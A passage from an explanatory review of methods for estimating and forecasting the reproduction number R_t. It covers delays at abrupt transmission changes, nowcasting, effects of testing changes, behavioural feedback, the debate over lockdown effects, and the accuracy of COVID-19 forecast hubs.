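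Goldwasser and colleagues' fast estimator, ConvRt, penalises the squared curvature of R_t. Another program, rtestim, penalises the absolute curvature, a method called trend filtering, which allows sharper local changes. Goldwasser and colleagues kept the squared penalty as their default because valid confidence intervals are still difficult to calculate for trend filtering.

Change-point models explicitly allow sudden changes in transmission. In one British model that Pellis and colleagues describe, the transmission rate stays constant between change points. The modellers placed these on the dates of major interventions or where the data had visibly turned, and they allowed a final change three weeks before the last data point. Using three weeks of data reduced the noise in the newest estimate but made it an average over that whole period. Fits made two and four weeks after the first lockdown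 also gave different values for the same past dates. Placing a change point on a known date is sensible for a lockdown, but less helpful when people start avoiding each other without an announcement.

Creswell and colleagues (2023) do not fix the number or dates of changes in advance. According to Xu and colleagues, Creswell's Bayesian nonparametric method uses a Pitman–Yor process, which assigns probabilities to the different ways of dividing the days of the epidemic into groups, each with a single value of R_t. An additional break must improve the fit enough to outweigh its lower prior probability. Xu and colleagues caution that the prior strongly influences the results when the series is short. The same difficulty probably arises just after a break, when three or four low counts could reflect either a change in transmission or chance.

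*Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest approach, Conditional Inverse Reproduction Learning (CIRL), which replaces most of these explicit assumptions with a neural network. The network estimates R_t from recent counts and the date. Training rewards values that reproduce the observed counts through the renewal equation. It also penalises day-to-day changes in R_t, but for large changes the penalty grows only linearly, like the absolute penalty above, so the estimate can still jump.

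### How late the estimates were on simulated breaks

Yu and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics with one abrupt change in R_t and 100 with two. Each began with two infected people, and the generation interval averaged eight days. They measured the delay from the true change to the first day the estimate crossed 1.

| Method | How R_t can move | Simulated test | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | Constant within a seven-day window | One or two abrupt changes | 6 days in both |
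| EpiNow2 | Smooth curve | One or two abrupt changes | 8 days with one change, 47 with two |
| CIRL | Flexible, with a penalty on daily changes | One or two abrupt changes | 1 day in both |
| EpiFilter, standard and extended | Small random daily steps | Abrupt changes, including 2 to 0.8 and back | Not measured |
| ConvRt and rtestim | Smooth or piecewise-smooth curve | Several curves with jumps | Not measured |
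| Temfack and Wyse | Recent trend continues, with noise | Smooth curves only | Not measured |

EpiEstim's six-day delay is about what its window length predicts. EpiNow2's 47-day delay apparently arose because its smooth curve merged the first change with the later reversal. Yu and colleagues also tested UDENet, an older neural method that in effect assumes exponential generation intervals. It missed 97 of the 100 single changes. CIRL missed one, in an epidemic so small that no day had more than four cases.

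The one-day figure for CIRL needs a large caveat because Yu and colleagues trained and scored the network on the same simulated counts, including those from after the break. Because the date is one of its inputs, the network could learn from later data that R_t had changed on a particular day. EpiEstim's estimate for a given day, by contrast, uses only counts up to that day. The result shows that CIRL can date a past break closely, but an analyst running it on the morning after a lockdown would probably wait longer than a day for a clear signal.

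CIRL was faster but less accurate. With one change in transmission, its median absolute error was 0.28, against 0.22 for both EpiEstim and EpiNow2. When Yu and colleagues replaced some of the counts with zeros to imitate missing reports, CIRL detected the change more reliably than EpiEstim. Its median delay rose to five days, with the middle half of the simulations between two and nine. EpiEstim's median stayed at six days, but the middle half ranged from −9 to 12, so in many simulations its estimate crossed 1 before transmission had changed.

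Goldwasser and colleagues compared average errors across whole curves. When the true R_t was constant apart from sudden jumps, the mean absolute error was 0.016 for ConvRt, 0.026 for EpiNow2, 0.034 for rtestim and 0.049 for EpiEstim. ConvRt took about a second and EpiNow2 almost two hours. Despite its low average error, ConvRt's curve was too smooth at the jumps, and its confidence intervals there missed the true value. Adding a step on the date of the intervention reduced the error to well below 0.01, but the analyst has to know the date. Goldwasser and colleagues think instant jumps are unlikely in practice because interventions often take effect gradually. That is reasonable for a school programme or a mask rule, but less so for the British lockdown of March 2020.

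The study tested sudden changes in transmission only in retrospect. Its real-time test used simulated influenza seasons without such jumps and scored each week's estimates for the latest seven days of available data. In the more variable season, ConvRt's error was 0.041, almost the same as EpiNow2's 0.043 and well below EpiEstim's 0.072.

Xu and colleagues tested an extended EpiFilter that includes reporting delays. In 100 simulations in which R_t fell from 2 to 0.8 and then returned to 2, the extension reduced the mean squared error from 0.124 to 0.04. They did not report how many days late either version was. For New York State in 2020, the standard version estimates that R_t reached 1 on 16 April, and the extended version estimates 11 April. Xu and colleagues consider the second date more accurate because it is closer to 6 April, which they give as the date of the stay-at-home order, but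 the state's order took effect on 22 March. Allowing for delays moves the estimated date by five days, but this comparison does not establish that the new date is correct.

Temfack and Wyse recovered the true curves well in their simulation, but it contained no sudden change in transmission. In the Irish data, their estimate fell lower than EpiNow2's in April 2022 and rose earlier afterwards. They attribute the difference to age structure, which seems to matter most near turning points, when the mix of infected people is shifting. The difference could be a real gain in speed, but this can't be checked because the true values for Ireland are unknown.

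### Infections reach the data late

Even a perfect estimator cannot detect a change in transmission until the affected cases are reported. For COVID-19, Goldwasser and colleagues put symptom onset about five days after infection and the case report about five days later. An estimate from a seven-day window of reported cases would therefore fall below 1 about sixteen days after the reproduction number dropped from 1.5 to 0.8. If CIRL's one-day delay held in real time, the total delay would still be about eleven days.

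Hospital and death data are slower. Pellis and colleagues explain that the British change-point model could not have detected a change in the last ten days because it used only hospital data. A second British model relied mainly on deaths, which contained no information about infections in the previous two weeks. Its modellers filled the gap with mobility and school attendance data, which were available almost immediately, and assumed that R_t would change in proportion to contacts. But mobility data exaggerated the changes in transmission during the first wave and understated them in the second half of 2020. The model's estimates often disagreed with those of other groups just when the government changed its measures. The faster data helped less than expected because the link between mobility and transmission was changing.

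Delays also blur a sudden change in transmission because they differ from person to person. Gostic and colleagues warn that subtracting a typical or randomly drawn delay from each report introduces bias. Suppose 100 people catch the disease on day 0, and half appear in the data after 5 days and half after 15. Subtracting the average delay of 10 days places 50 infections on day −5 and 50 on day 5. Subtracting randomly drawn delays places 50 on day 0, but 25 on day −10 and 25 on day 10. Both methods spread one day's infections to earlier and later dates, so an overnight drop in transmission would look like a slow decline that began before the lockdown.

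Deconvolution does better. It estimates the infection curve that would have produced the reports after realistic delays. ConvRt does this before estimating R_t, while EpiNow2 estimates infections and R_t together. EpiEstim does not reconstruct infections itself, but analysts can give it a reconstructed infection curve.

Deconvolution is unstable at the end of the series, where most of the relevant reports have not yet arrived. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that pulls R_t towards a constant value in the final days. A strong penalty prevents large swings but can hide a real change. For US influenza on 31 December 2023, estimates with a strong penalty missed a sharp decline almost entirely, while estimates with a weak one could overshoot it badly. The default setting gave an R_t of about 1.0 and EpiNow2 gave 1.1, but the complete data for the season gave about 0.9.

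Goldwasser and colleagues suggest comparing estimates across several strengths of the penalty. If all of them are below 1, it is fairly safe to conclude that the epidemic is shrinking. If only some are, the recent data are not enough to tell, and the decision depends on which mistake would be worse. An official who fears missing a surge might reasonably act on the higher estimates.

### Nowcasting the missing reports

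The most recent case counts are incomplete as well as late, because some cases from the last few days have not yet been reported. Statisticians call this right truncation. A trend line of public AI models is similarly incomplete when the newest models are unreleased.

For an example, suppose that 100 people fall ill every day and R_t is 1. Health officials learn of 30% of them on the same day, 60% by the next day, 80% by the day after, 95% by the third day and everyone by the fourth. Today's table of cases by date of symptoms will then end with 100, 95, 80, 60 and 30. Suppose also that 20%, 50% and 30% of transmission happens one, two and three days after infection, and that symptom dates can stand in for infection dates. The weighted sum for today is

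0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 95 = 80.5

and the estimate of R_t is 30/80.5, or 0.37. A perfectly steady epidemic appears to be collapsing, and it will appear to be collapsing again tomorrow.

A nowcast divides each count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. Today's 30 becomes 30/0.3 = 100, yesterday's 60 becomes 60/0.6 = 100, and R_t returns to 1. The corrected figure for today is less certain than a complete count, with a standard deviation of about 18 instead of 10. It will also be wrong if the assumed delays are wrong. If a holiday reduces same-day reporting from 30% to 20%, the nowcast for today will be 67 and R_t will seem to have fallen by a third.

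Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, explain that analysts have to estimate the delays from truncated data too. The records include people who fell ill yesterday only if their cases were reported within a day. Averaging the delays in recent records would therefore make reporting look faster than it is, and the nowcast would correct too little. Using symptom dates still helps, because the remaining delay back to infection is just the incubation period, which generally doesn't depend on the reporting system.

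Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, describe a simulated epidemic whose transmission rate falls by two thirds on day 100. Reports arrive ten days late on average. With data through day 150, the estimated R_t falls again in the final days, although transmission has not changed since day 100. This second fall disappears when the data extend to day 200. Xiong and colleagues say that real-time estimates usually need another 7 to 14 days of data to settle. Many analysts discard the last week or two, which removes the false signal but also the most useful part of the series.

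Their alternative is to forecast reported cases 14 days ahead, reconstruct infections from the extended series, and then estimate R_t. This moves the unstable end of the reconstruction into the forecast period, beyond the days of interest. They tested the method on Hong Kong's epidemic from July to December 2022, using the average forecast of the three best of ten models. Compared with simple persistence forecasts, this average reduced the root mean square error by 10% for case numbers and 38% for R_t. The much larger gain for R_t suggests that most of the benefit came from stabilising the end of the reconstruction rather than from especially accurate case forecasts.

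That result is useful for routine monitoring but is weaker evidence about sudden changes. The forecasts replace reports that have not yet arrived, so a change in transmission yesterday will show up only if the forecasting models predict it. Xiong and colleagues also measured accuracy against later estimates that used a seven-day window, so their error figures do not include the delay from the window.

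### When the counting changes

Reported cases also vary by day of the week. In the Irish data, they were lowest on Sundays and Mondays and highest on Thursdays. With a one-day window, this pattern makes the R_t estimate rise and fall every week. A seven-day window mostly removes the effect because it always includes each day of the week once. This is a good reason to accept the longer window's delay even when cases are plentiful.

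Models can instead include a factor for each weekday. Temfack and Wyse divide the average count for that weekday by the average for all days, using the last 16 complete weeks. If Sundays average 70 cases and all days average 100, the model predicts 30% fewer reports on a Sunday and does not treat the dip as a fall in transmission. Goldwasser and colleagues estimate these factors while fitting the model. Temfack and Wyse decided against this for their age-stratified model, partly because it could confuse reporting patterns with real changes in transmission. However, their fixed factors will be wrong if the weekly pattern changes.

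Changes in testing are harder to handle because the detection rate cancels out of R_t only if it is constant. Suppose infections are steady, with R_t at 1, and a new testing programme doubles the detection rate overnight, raising reported cases from 100 to 200 a day. The generation intervals used above give the following one-day estimates.

| Day of the new programme | Reported cases | Weighted sum of past cases | Estimated R_t |
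|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| First | 200 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Second | 200 | 120 | 1.67 |
| Third | 200 | 170 | 1.18 |
| Fourth | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

For three days, the epidemic seems to be growing. The false signal ends on the fourth day, when the earlier cases in the weighted sum also come from the new programme. A seven-day window reduces the peak to about 1.27 but keeps the estimate above 1 for nine days, long enough that an analyst who waited for confirmation would wrongly conclude that the epidemic was growing.

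A gradual expansion of testing can be more misleading. A detection rate that rises by 5% a day doubles in about two weeks, and the estimated R_t is 1.11 throughout. The counts match those of a slowly growing epidemic, so no choice of window or penalty can separate the two explanations. Pellis and colleagues say that British groups using the Cori method generally did not account for changes in testing, because they had too little data on how testing varied over time and between places.

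Hong Kong and Ireland both changed their testing during the study periods. Hong Kong began accepting rapid antigen tests on 26 February 2022, at the height of its largest wave. Xiong and colleagues counted only laboratory-confirmed cases, and their estimate of R_t fell from above 3.5 in February to about 1 by 6 March. Much of that fall was surely real, but people who switched to rapid tests dropped out of the laboratory counts, which would have lowered the estimate even if transmission had stayed constant.

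In 2022, Irish officials restricted laboratory testing mainly to higher-risk groups, so Temfack and Wyse gave each age group its own detection rate. The starting values ranged from 18% for people under 25 to 42% for those aged 65 and over. After four and a half months of case counts, the estimated rates had hardly moved. The counts contained little information about how many infections they missed, so the rates had to come from outside evidence, such as testing policy and a national antibody survey. Random swab surveys, which Britain ran during the pandemic, can provide more timely evidence because their results do not depend on who seeks a test.

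## What happens when people respond to the epidemic or to the forecast?

Some changes in R_t happen because people react to the epidemic. When infections rise, people cancel dinners and work from home, often before any government tells them to, and R_t falls; they go out again once infections drop. A forecaster who ignores these reactions can misjudge where the epidemic is heading and what a policy achieved.

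### A model with one reaction

Let I be the number of new infections per day, and let k measure how strongly people react to it:

R = R0 / (1 + kI)

Suppose that R0 is 2.5 and k is 0.01, and ignore immunity. At 100 infections a day, people have halved their risky contacts and R is 1.25. R reaches 1 when 1 + 0.01 × I equals 2.5, which happens at 150 infections a day. Infections settle at that level because people become more careful when they rise above it and less careful when they fall below it.

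In a model where each generation takes five days and people react to the infection count from five days earlier, an outbreak that starts at 10 infections a day grows to 23, 46, 79, 110 and 131 in successive generations. When it reaches 46, the latest observed R is about 2. A forecaster who assumes R stays at that value will predict about 800 infections a day 20 days later. The model gives 142, even without government action.

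Now suppose that the epidemic has settled at 150 infections a day and the government closes enough venues to halve R0 to 1.25. R drops at once to 0.5. As infections fall, people relax, and within a month R is back above 0.9. It returns to 1 when infections settle at 25 a day. The policy has cut daily infections by five-sixths, but R is 1 in settled regions both with and without it, so a regression of R on the policy in those regions would estimate its effect as zero.

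The policy affects both the number of infections and how careful people have to be. To keep R at 1, voluntary caution has to cut transmission by 60% without the policy, but by only 20% with it.

In a real epidemic the plateau would eventually end, because people gain immunity. *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) traces this family of models to Capasso and Serio, who in 1978 let the infection rate fall as more people became infected. They found a single peak, as in the ordinary SIR model. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) applies the reaction formula above to the share of people currently infected and also gets one peak whenever R starts above 1. Immediate reactions therefore flatten an epidemic but do not produce repeated waves.

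### Reacting too late

Late reactions can produce waves. Suppose people in the example respond to the infection count from 20 days ago instead of five days ago. When the outbreak passes 150 infections a day, they are still reacting to a count of about 10. Infections peak at roughly 1,050 a day on day 35, and people stay cautious long after infections start to fall. By day 60 there are about three infections a day, and the next wave begins soon afterwards.

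Zhang, Scarabel and colleagues (2023), in *Renewal equations for delayed population behaviour adaptation coupled with disease transmission dynamics*, worked out when such waves die away. Their model uses the same reaction formula with a fixed delay, which covers both the time until infections become known and the time people need to act. They assumed an R0 of 2.8 and an average infectious period of 14 days. With a 20-day delay, the waves shrank and infections settled at a steady level. With a 45-day delay, each early wave peaked higher than the last until the waves reached a regular cycle. They calculated that, in this case, the waves stop dying away once the delay exceeds about 38 days.

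The critical delay is proportional to the infectious period, so when the infectious period is shorter, a shorter delay can cause lasting waves. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the infectious period to about four days, a 14-day delay caused lasting waves with peaks about 40 days apart. The strength of the reaction, k, determines the number of infections at which the population settles but does not affect the critical delay.

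R0 does affect the critical delay. With an infectious period of five days, the critical delay is about 15 days when R0 is 2.5 and about 43 days when a policy has halved R0 to 1.25. The policy therefore makes the epidemic steadier as well as smaller, which a comparison of average R would also miss.

A fixed delay is a strong assumption, because some people respond to today's news and others to events from a month ago. Information-index models represent this variation by letting behaviour depend on a weighted average of past infections, with weights called the memory kernel. In *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory*, Andò, De Reggi and colleagues (2025) studied kernels with different amounts of spread around the average delay. The table applies their stability conditions, and Zhang and colleagues' condition for a fixed delay, to an epidemic with an R0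 of 2.5 and an infectious period of five days.

| Spread of delays (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | Average delay beyond which waves persist |
|---|---|
| None, everyone reacts after the same delay | 15 days |
| 58% | 33 days |
| 71% | 53 days |
| 100%, with memory fading exponentially | Waves always die away |

Waves occur only when many people change their behaviour at about the same time. A national lockdown, which changes everyone's behaviour on one day, is probably closer to the first row than scattered private decisions are. Andò and colleagues also found that a small amount of unavoidable contact, such as essential work, can stop the waves.

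In the models, a fast and highly infectious disease comes in waves only if people react with an average delay of at least 10 to 20 days. COVID-19 deaths came about three weeks after infection, so people who reacted to deaths could plausibly have reacted late enough to cause the waves of 2020. Seasons and changes in government policy could also have caused them, and the models leave both out.

### Plateaus and fatigue

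*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) starts from the first wave in the United States, when daily deaths in many states rose quickly and then stayed high or declined slowly. An ordinary epidemic model could not easily explain this, because most people were still susceptible.

They added a reaction to daily deaths to an SEIR model:

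transmission = normal transmission / (1 + (δ/δ_c)^m)

Here δ is the number of deaths per day, δ_c is the number at which people halve their transmission, and m sets how abruptly they react. Deaths level off at about δ_c × (R0 − 1)^(1/m) per day. In a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3 and a δ_c of 50, they level off at about 100 a day for m = 1 and 59 a day for m = 4. If 1% of infections are fatal, 100 deaths a day means 10,000 infections a day, or 0.1% of the population. Immunity builds up slowly at that rate, so the plateau can last for months.

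Weitz and colleagues then compared the model with Google mobility data for 17 states. In most states, mobility started to rise before deaths peaked, although it should have stayed low until then if people were reacting to deaths. They suggest that people grew tired of staying at home, and a version of their model with fatigue reproduces the pattern. If contacts return to normal in that version and nothing else changes, the epidemic grows until immunity stops it. If people also keep up precautions such as masks, deaths peak once, shortly after the low point in mobility, as they did in nearly all the states.

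People may have relaxed before deaths peaked because of fatigue, or because they were following case counts and infections peak weeks before deaths do. Mobility data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Feedback inside the renewal equation

Cheng and Zou (2025), in *On final and peak sizes of an epidemic with latency*, build people's reaction to the epidemic into the renewal equation. They multiply the number of susceptible people by P, the fraction who are not taking precautions. P falls as a measure of severity rises, and that measure can be a weighted sum of present and past infections. They show that, in some models, this reaction lowers both the peak and the level of immunity at which the epidemic starts to shrink.

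P reduces transmission from recent and older infections by the same proportion, so standard estimators of R_t still work on past data. Forecasting is harder because future R_t depends on infections that have not happened yet. The forecaster needs a rule for how people will react, and that rule can't be derived from the latest R_t.

### The argument over lockdowns

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to measure what governments achieved, in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used a renewal equation to infer infections from deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They considered five interventions: advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown.

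In their model, R_t could change only on the date of an intervention. Each intervention had the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last one in each country, usually lockdown, also had an effect specific to that country.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R_t fell from an average of about 3.8 to 0.66, and that lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). The other interventions came too close together for the model to separate their effects. They also estimated that the interventions had prevented 3.1 million deaths, by comparing actual deaths with a scenario in which R_t stayed at its starting value. They called this scenario illustrative and acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour even without the interventions. In the simple feedback model, R falls from 2.5 to 1 with no intervention, so the estimate of deaths prevented could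 be much too high.

*The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020) reran the original code and focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Sweden's R_t also fell below 1. In the model, the country's ban on public events accounted for this drop, with an estimated 71% reduction in R_t. The same kind of ban had an estimated effect of less than 2% in the other ten countries.

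Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model was attributing most of the fall in transmission to whichever intervention came last. They tested this by changing how the interventions were defined for Sweden. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban on public events. It also moved older students to online teaching but kept schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as a school closure. Each combination made a different intervention the last one, and each time the last one explained most of the fall. They did not dispute that the interventions together had reduced transmission, but concluded that nobody could reliably measure the effect of each one, including lockdown, from these data.

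In a reply published alongside the criticism, Flaxman and colleagues conceded that their model needed a large effect specific to Sweden and that they could have said so more clearly. They also agreed that data from a single country could not separate the effects of the interventions, but maintained that comparing countries could identify the effect of lockdown. They estimated the probability that lockdown was the most effective intervention at 76% in the model Soltesz and colleagues preferred, 96% when they analysed each country separately and averaged the results, and 100% in two models that let effects vary between countries.

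They also simulated epidemics in which one intervention had an average effect of 59% and the others about 5%. To represent spontaneous changes in behaviour, they added an unobserved drop in transmission at a random date. Their model recovered the true effects, which is useful evidence against the claim that it always favours the last intervention. But people spontaneously become more cautious as deaths rise, and the same deaths lead governments to impose lockdowns. The simulation did not test that case.

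Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, questioned the assumption that R_t changes only on intervention dates. He let R_t vary smoothly in the same renewal model and estimated that fatal infections in the United Kingdom were already falling before the lockdown of 24 March 2020. A method that assumes no epidemic model gave the same result. In Sweden, infections most likely peaked only a day or two later than in the United Kingdom. Wood's estimates suggest that the British lockdown deepened a decline that had already begun. Pellis and colleagues instead credit the lockdown with starting the decline.

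His method has the opposite weakness to Flaxman and colleagues' method. In a simulation where infections doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped by 80%, it put the peak two or three days before lockdown instead of one, because a smooth curve cannot turn that sharply. Adding a step at lockdown did not solve the problem. The model then estimated a large drop even in simulated data that had none, and it still estimated one when he moved the step to another date.

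The two sides agree that R_t fell a long way in March 2020, but they disagree about what happened within a period of a week or two. Death data blur dates by about that much, so much of the answer depends on the assumption about how R_t can change.

### What phones recorded

Mobile phone data show behaviour more directly than deaths do. In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. They compared similar businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where only one side had a shutdown order. Total visits fell by more than 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained about 7 of those points. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute found that orders also had modest effects in two later periods. Recent local deaths reduced visits in the summer of 2020,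 while the cumulative death toll mattered more afterwards.

The order of events supports this. According to *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders*, the share of people staying at home in the District of Columbia rose from 27% to 54% over two weeks in mid-March, before the stay-at-home order there. In most states, the share rose more before the order than after it.

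In European studies, policy explains more of the fall in mobility. *How effective are social distancing policies?* finds that Germans travelled 30% less between 16 March and 2 April 2020 than in 2019, and estimates that they would have travelled only 3.9% less without the policies. Across 27 countries, *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility* links mandatory stay-at-home orders to 16.7% less mobility and voluntary ones to 8.4% less, although the uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap. Mobility fell by about 20% in Sweden and about 70% in Spain.

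Some of this disagreement may come from timing. Many American orders took effect when people were already staying home, so the orders had less behaviour left to change. Border comparisons can also understate a policy's effect. If an order in one county alarms people in the next, visits fall in both, and the comparison counts the shared decline as voluntary.

The relationship also varied with the type of behaviour. In the Netherlands between 2020 and 2023, people increased every protective behaviour except handwashing when the pandemic became more severe, according to *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. When parts of the economy were closed, people travelled less for recreation, but their travel to work did not clearly change. The analysis overestimated the effect of government measures when it left out people's own reactions to severity.

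None of these studies measures transmission itself. A shop visit with a mask is safer than one without, and a dinner at a friend's home does not appear in business records. The American evidence that fear caused most of the decline is strong for shopping but weaker for infections.

### Why intervention dates make a poor experiment

Governments impose restrictions when infections are rising, and people become more careful at the same time. The restrictions are therefore endogenous, and their timing provides information about the epidemic.

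Suppose that, when infections reach 100 a day in the feedback model, a government introduces a policy that halves transmission. By then voluntary caution has already lowered R from 2.5 to 1.25, and the policy lowers it further to 0.625. An analyst who compares R at the start of the outbreak with R after the policy will credit the policy with a 75% reduction, although its true effect is 50%. The comparison of settled regions gave zero, so the estimate depends on when the analyst measures R.

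Staggered timing can help analysts estimate a policy's effect. Suppose two identical regions both have 100 infections a day, and one imposes the policy two weeks earlier because its parliament happens to be in session. On the first day, R is 0.625 in that region and 1.25 in the other, so the comparison gives the correct reduction of 50%. Five days later, people in the first region have begun to relax and people in the second have become more careful, so the apparent reduction is only 31%, and after ten days it is 19%. The analyst therefore has to compare the regions quickly, which is difficult with delayed data, or adjust for how people react to infections.

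The reason the dates differ also matters. If the first region acted earlier because its hospitals were filling up, its residents were probably more frightened too. In Europe, governments introduced their main measures between 2 and 29 March 2020, often several within days of each other, so there was little variation in timing to compare.

An instrument is a variable that affects whether or when a policy starts but influences infections only through the policy. The parliamentary timetable might qualify, if its dates were set without regard to the epidemic and people did not change their behaviour because they expected a vote. Good instruments are rare, because most things that delay a lockdown also affect how dangerous people think the epidemic is.

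Outside shocks can help to measure k, the effect of infections on behaviour. Suppose one infected traveller happened to start a large cluster in one town but not in a similar town nearby. The difference in how people in the two towns behaved afterwards would help to estimate k. An analyst could then combine k with an estimate of the policy effect to work out what would have happened without the policy. Having only one of these estimates would leave much of the answer to assumption.

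### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts. Suppose that there are 100 infections a day, that R0 is 2.5, and that people now respond to the published forecast, F, for the next generation. The outcome will be

next infections = 250 / (1 + 0.01 × F)

A forecaster who ignores how people react to the forecast will publish 250 infections a day. This alarms people, so only 71 infections a day follow. If the forecaster had published 71 instead, people would have relaxed and infections would have risen to 146 a day.

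The one forecast that comes true is 116 infections a day, because publishing it makes people react just enough to produce that many. To find this number, the forecaster has to know how people respond to forecasts. That is harder to measure than their response to infections, since they may not believe the forecast or may never hear of it.

Self-defeating forecasts are hard to score. The forecast of 250 correctly described what would have happened if nobody had reacted, and it may have been the most useful number to publish, but as a prediction it was wrong by a factor of three and a half. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating the behaviour they assume, so that others can later check whether the assumption or the epidemic model failed. They can't excuse a wrong forecast as self-defeating without evidence that people heard the warning and changed their behaviour because of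 it.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship that holds under one policy may break under another, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique. In the feedback model, an analyst who had only seen R settle at 1 might wrongly expect a policy that halves transmission to keep R at 0.5 indefinitely. AI companies that change their plans in response to a published capability trend would make the trend harder to extrapolate for the same reason.

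Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves, using quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. In the example those are k and the original R0, and an analyst who knew them would correctly predict the fall from 150 infections a day to 25. But if people tire of caution, as Weitz and colleagues suspect they did in 2020, k falls during the epidemic, and a value measured in March may be too high for a forecast in June.

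## How accurate were epidemic forecasts at turning points?

To forecast with a renewal model, epidemiologists estimate R_t, assume how it will change over the coming weeks, and simulate the epidemic forward. The model includes each simulated day's infections in the weighted sum it uses to calculate the next day's. The assumption about R_t matters most near a turning point, because past case counts contain little information about what people or governments will do next week.

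### When R changes just after the forecast

Suppose 1,000 people caught a disease last week, R is 1.3, and every generation interval is one week. Each week's infections are then R times the previous week's. A forecaster who holds R constant predicts 1,300, 1,690, 2,197 and 2,856 infections for the next four weeks.

If R falls to 0.8 the day after the forecast, actual weekly infections are 800, 640, 512 and 410. The forecast is about 60% too high after one week and seven times too high after four. A constant forecast of 1,000 infections a week would have been 2.4 times too high in the fourth week.

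Allowing for uncertainty in today's R would not have made the forecast accurate. If R could be anything from 1.2 to 1.4, the prediction for week four runs from about 2,070 to 3,840. If the forecaster instead starts from 1.3 and lets R drift at random, with a typical weekly step of 10%, the 95% interval runs from about 980 to 8,400. That is too wide to be much use to a hospital, and it still excludes the actual figure of 410. In practice, the starting estimate of R is also a week or more old, so R may already have changed when the forecast comes out.

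Forecasters can choose other assumptions. Projecting Temfack and Wyse's random walk forward would extend the recent trend in transmission. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, reviewed American teams' COVID-19 models. Some teams assumed that existing restrictions would continue, and others assumed that R would return to 1. One team's model switched restrictions on or off when projected deaths crossed eight per million people per day.

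### How to score a range

Most of these teams published ranges as well as single numbers, so evaluators need a score that rewards a range for being both narrow and right. The interval score does this for one range:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

Here u and l are the upper and lower ends of the range. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome falls inside the range. α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of miss adds a penalty of 40 points.

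In the example, the interval from 2,070 to 3,840 is 1,770 wide and misses the outcome of 410 by 1,660, for a score of about 68,000 (lower is better). A wider forecast of 400 to 2,500 contains the outcome and scores 2,100.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the error of the median forecast with the scores of several prediction intervals, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Because large epidemics produce large errors, evaluators usually divide a model's WIS by that of a naive baseline to get a relative WIS, which is below 1 when the model beats the baseline. The usual baseline predicts that every future week will look like the last observed one, with a range based on past week-to-week changes.

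Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated range, and it should be close to 95% for a 95% interval. A forecaster can achieve good coverage with uselessly wide ranges, so coverage needs to be read together with the WIS.

### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

The largest tests come from forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many teams in a common format before anyone knows the outcome. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models that predicted weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. The test covered 79 weeks and 55 locations, including every state and the nation.

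Eighteen models had a relative WIS below 1. The hub's ensemble, which combined the forecasts of all eligible models, scored best, at 0.61. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while coverage for the other models ranged from 31% to 93%. The ensemble rarely made the best forecast for a given state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

Those averages include many weeks in which little changed. When Cramer and colleagues examined waves with rapid changes, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in some of these waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes but were very wide.

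Case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time, even for the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts in November 2020. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

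Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by weeks. Many people who will die in the next fortnight have already tested positive, and nearly all the death models used case counts as an input. Case forecasters had no equally good early signal. Death forecasts were therefore more accurate, but less useful for reacting early.

### Rises, peaks and falls

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to sort weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most models did worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. They did comparatively well at peaks, where case numbers change slowly and a forecast can get the direction wrong without being far off that week.

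Teams often predicted the wrong direction. They predicted a clear increase more often for weeks that turned out to be peaks than for weeks in which cases were rising. The large errors came later, as in the example where R fell from 1.3 to 0.8.

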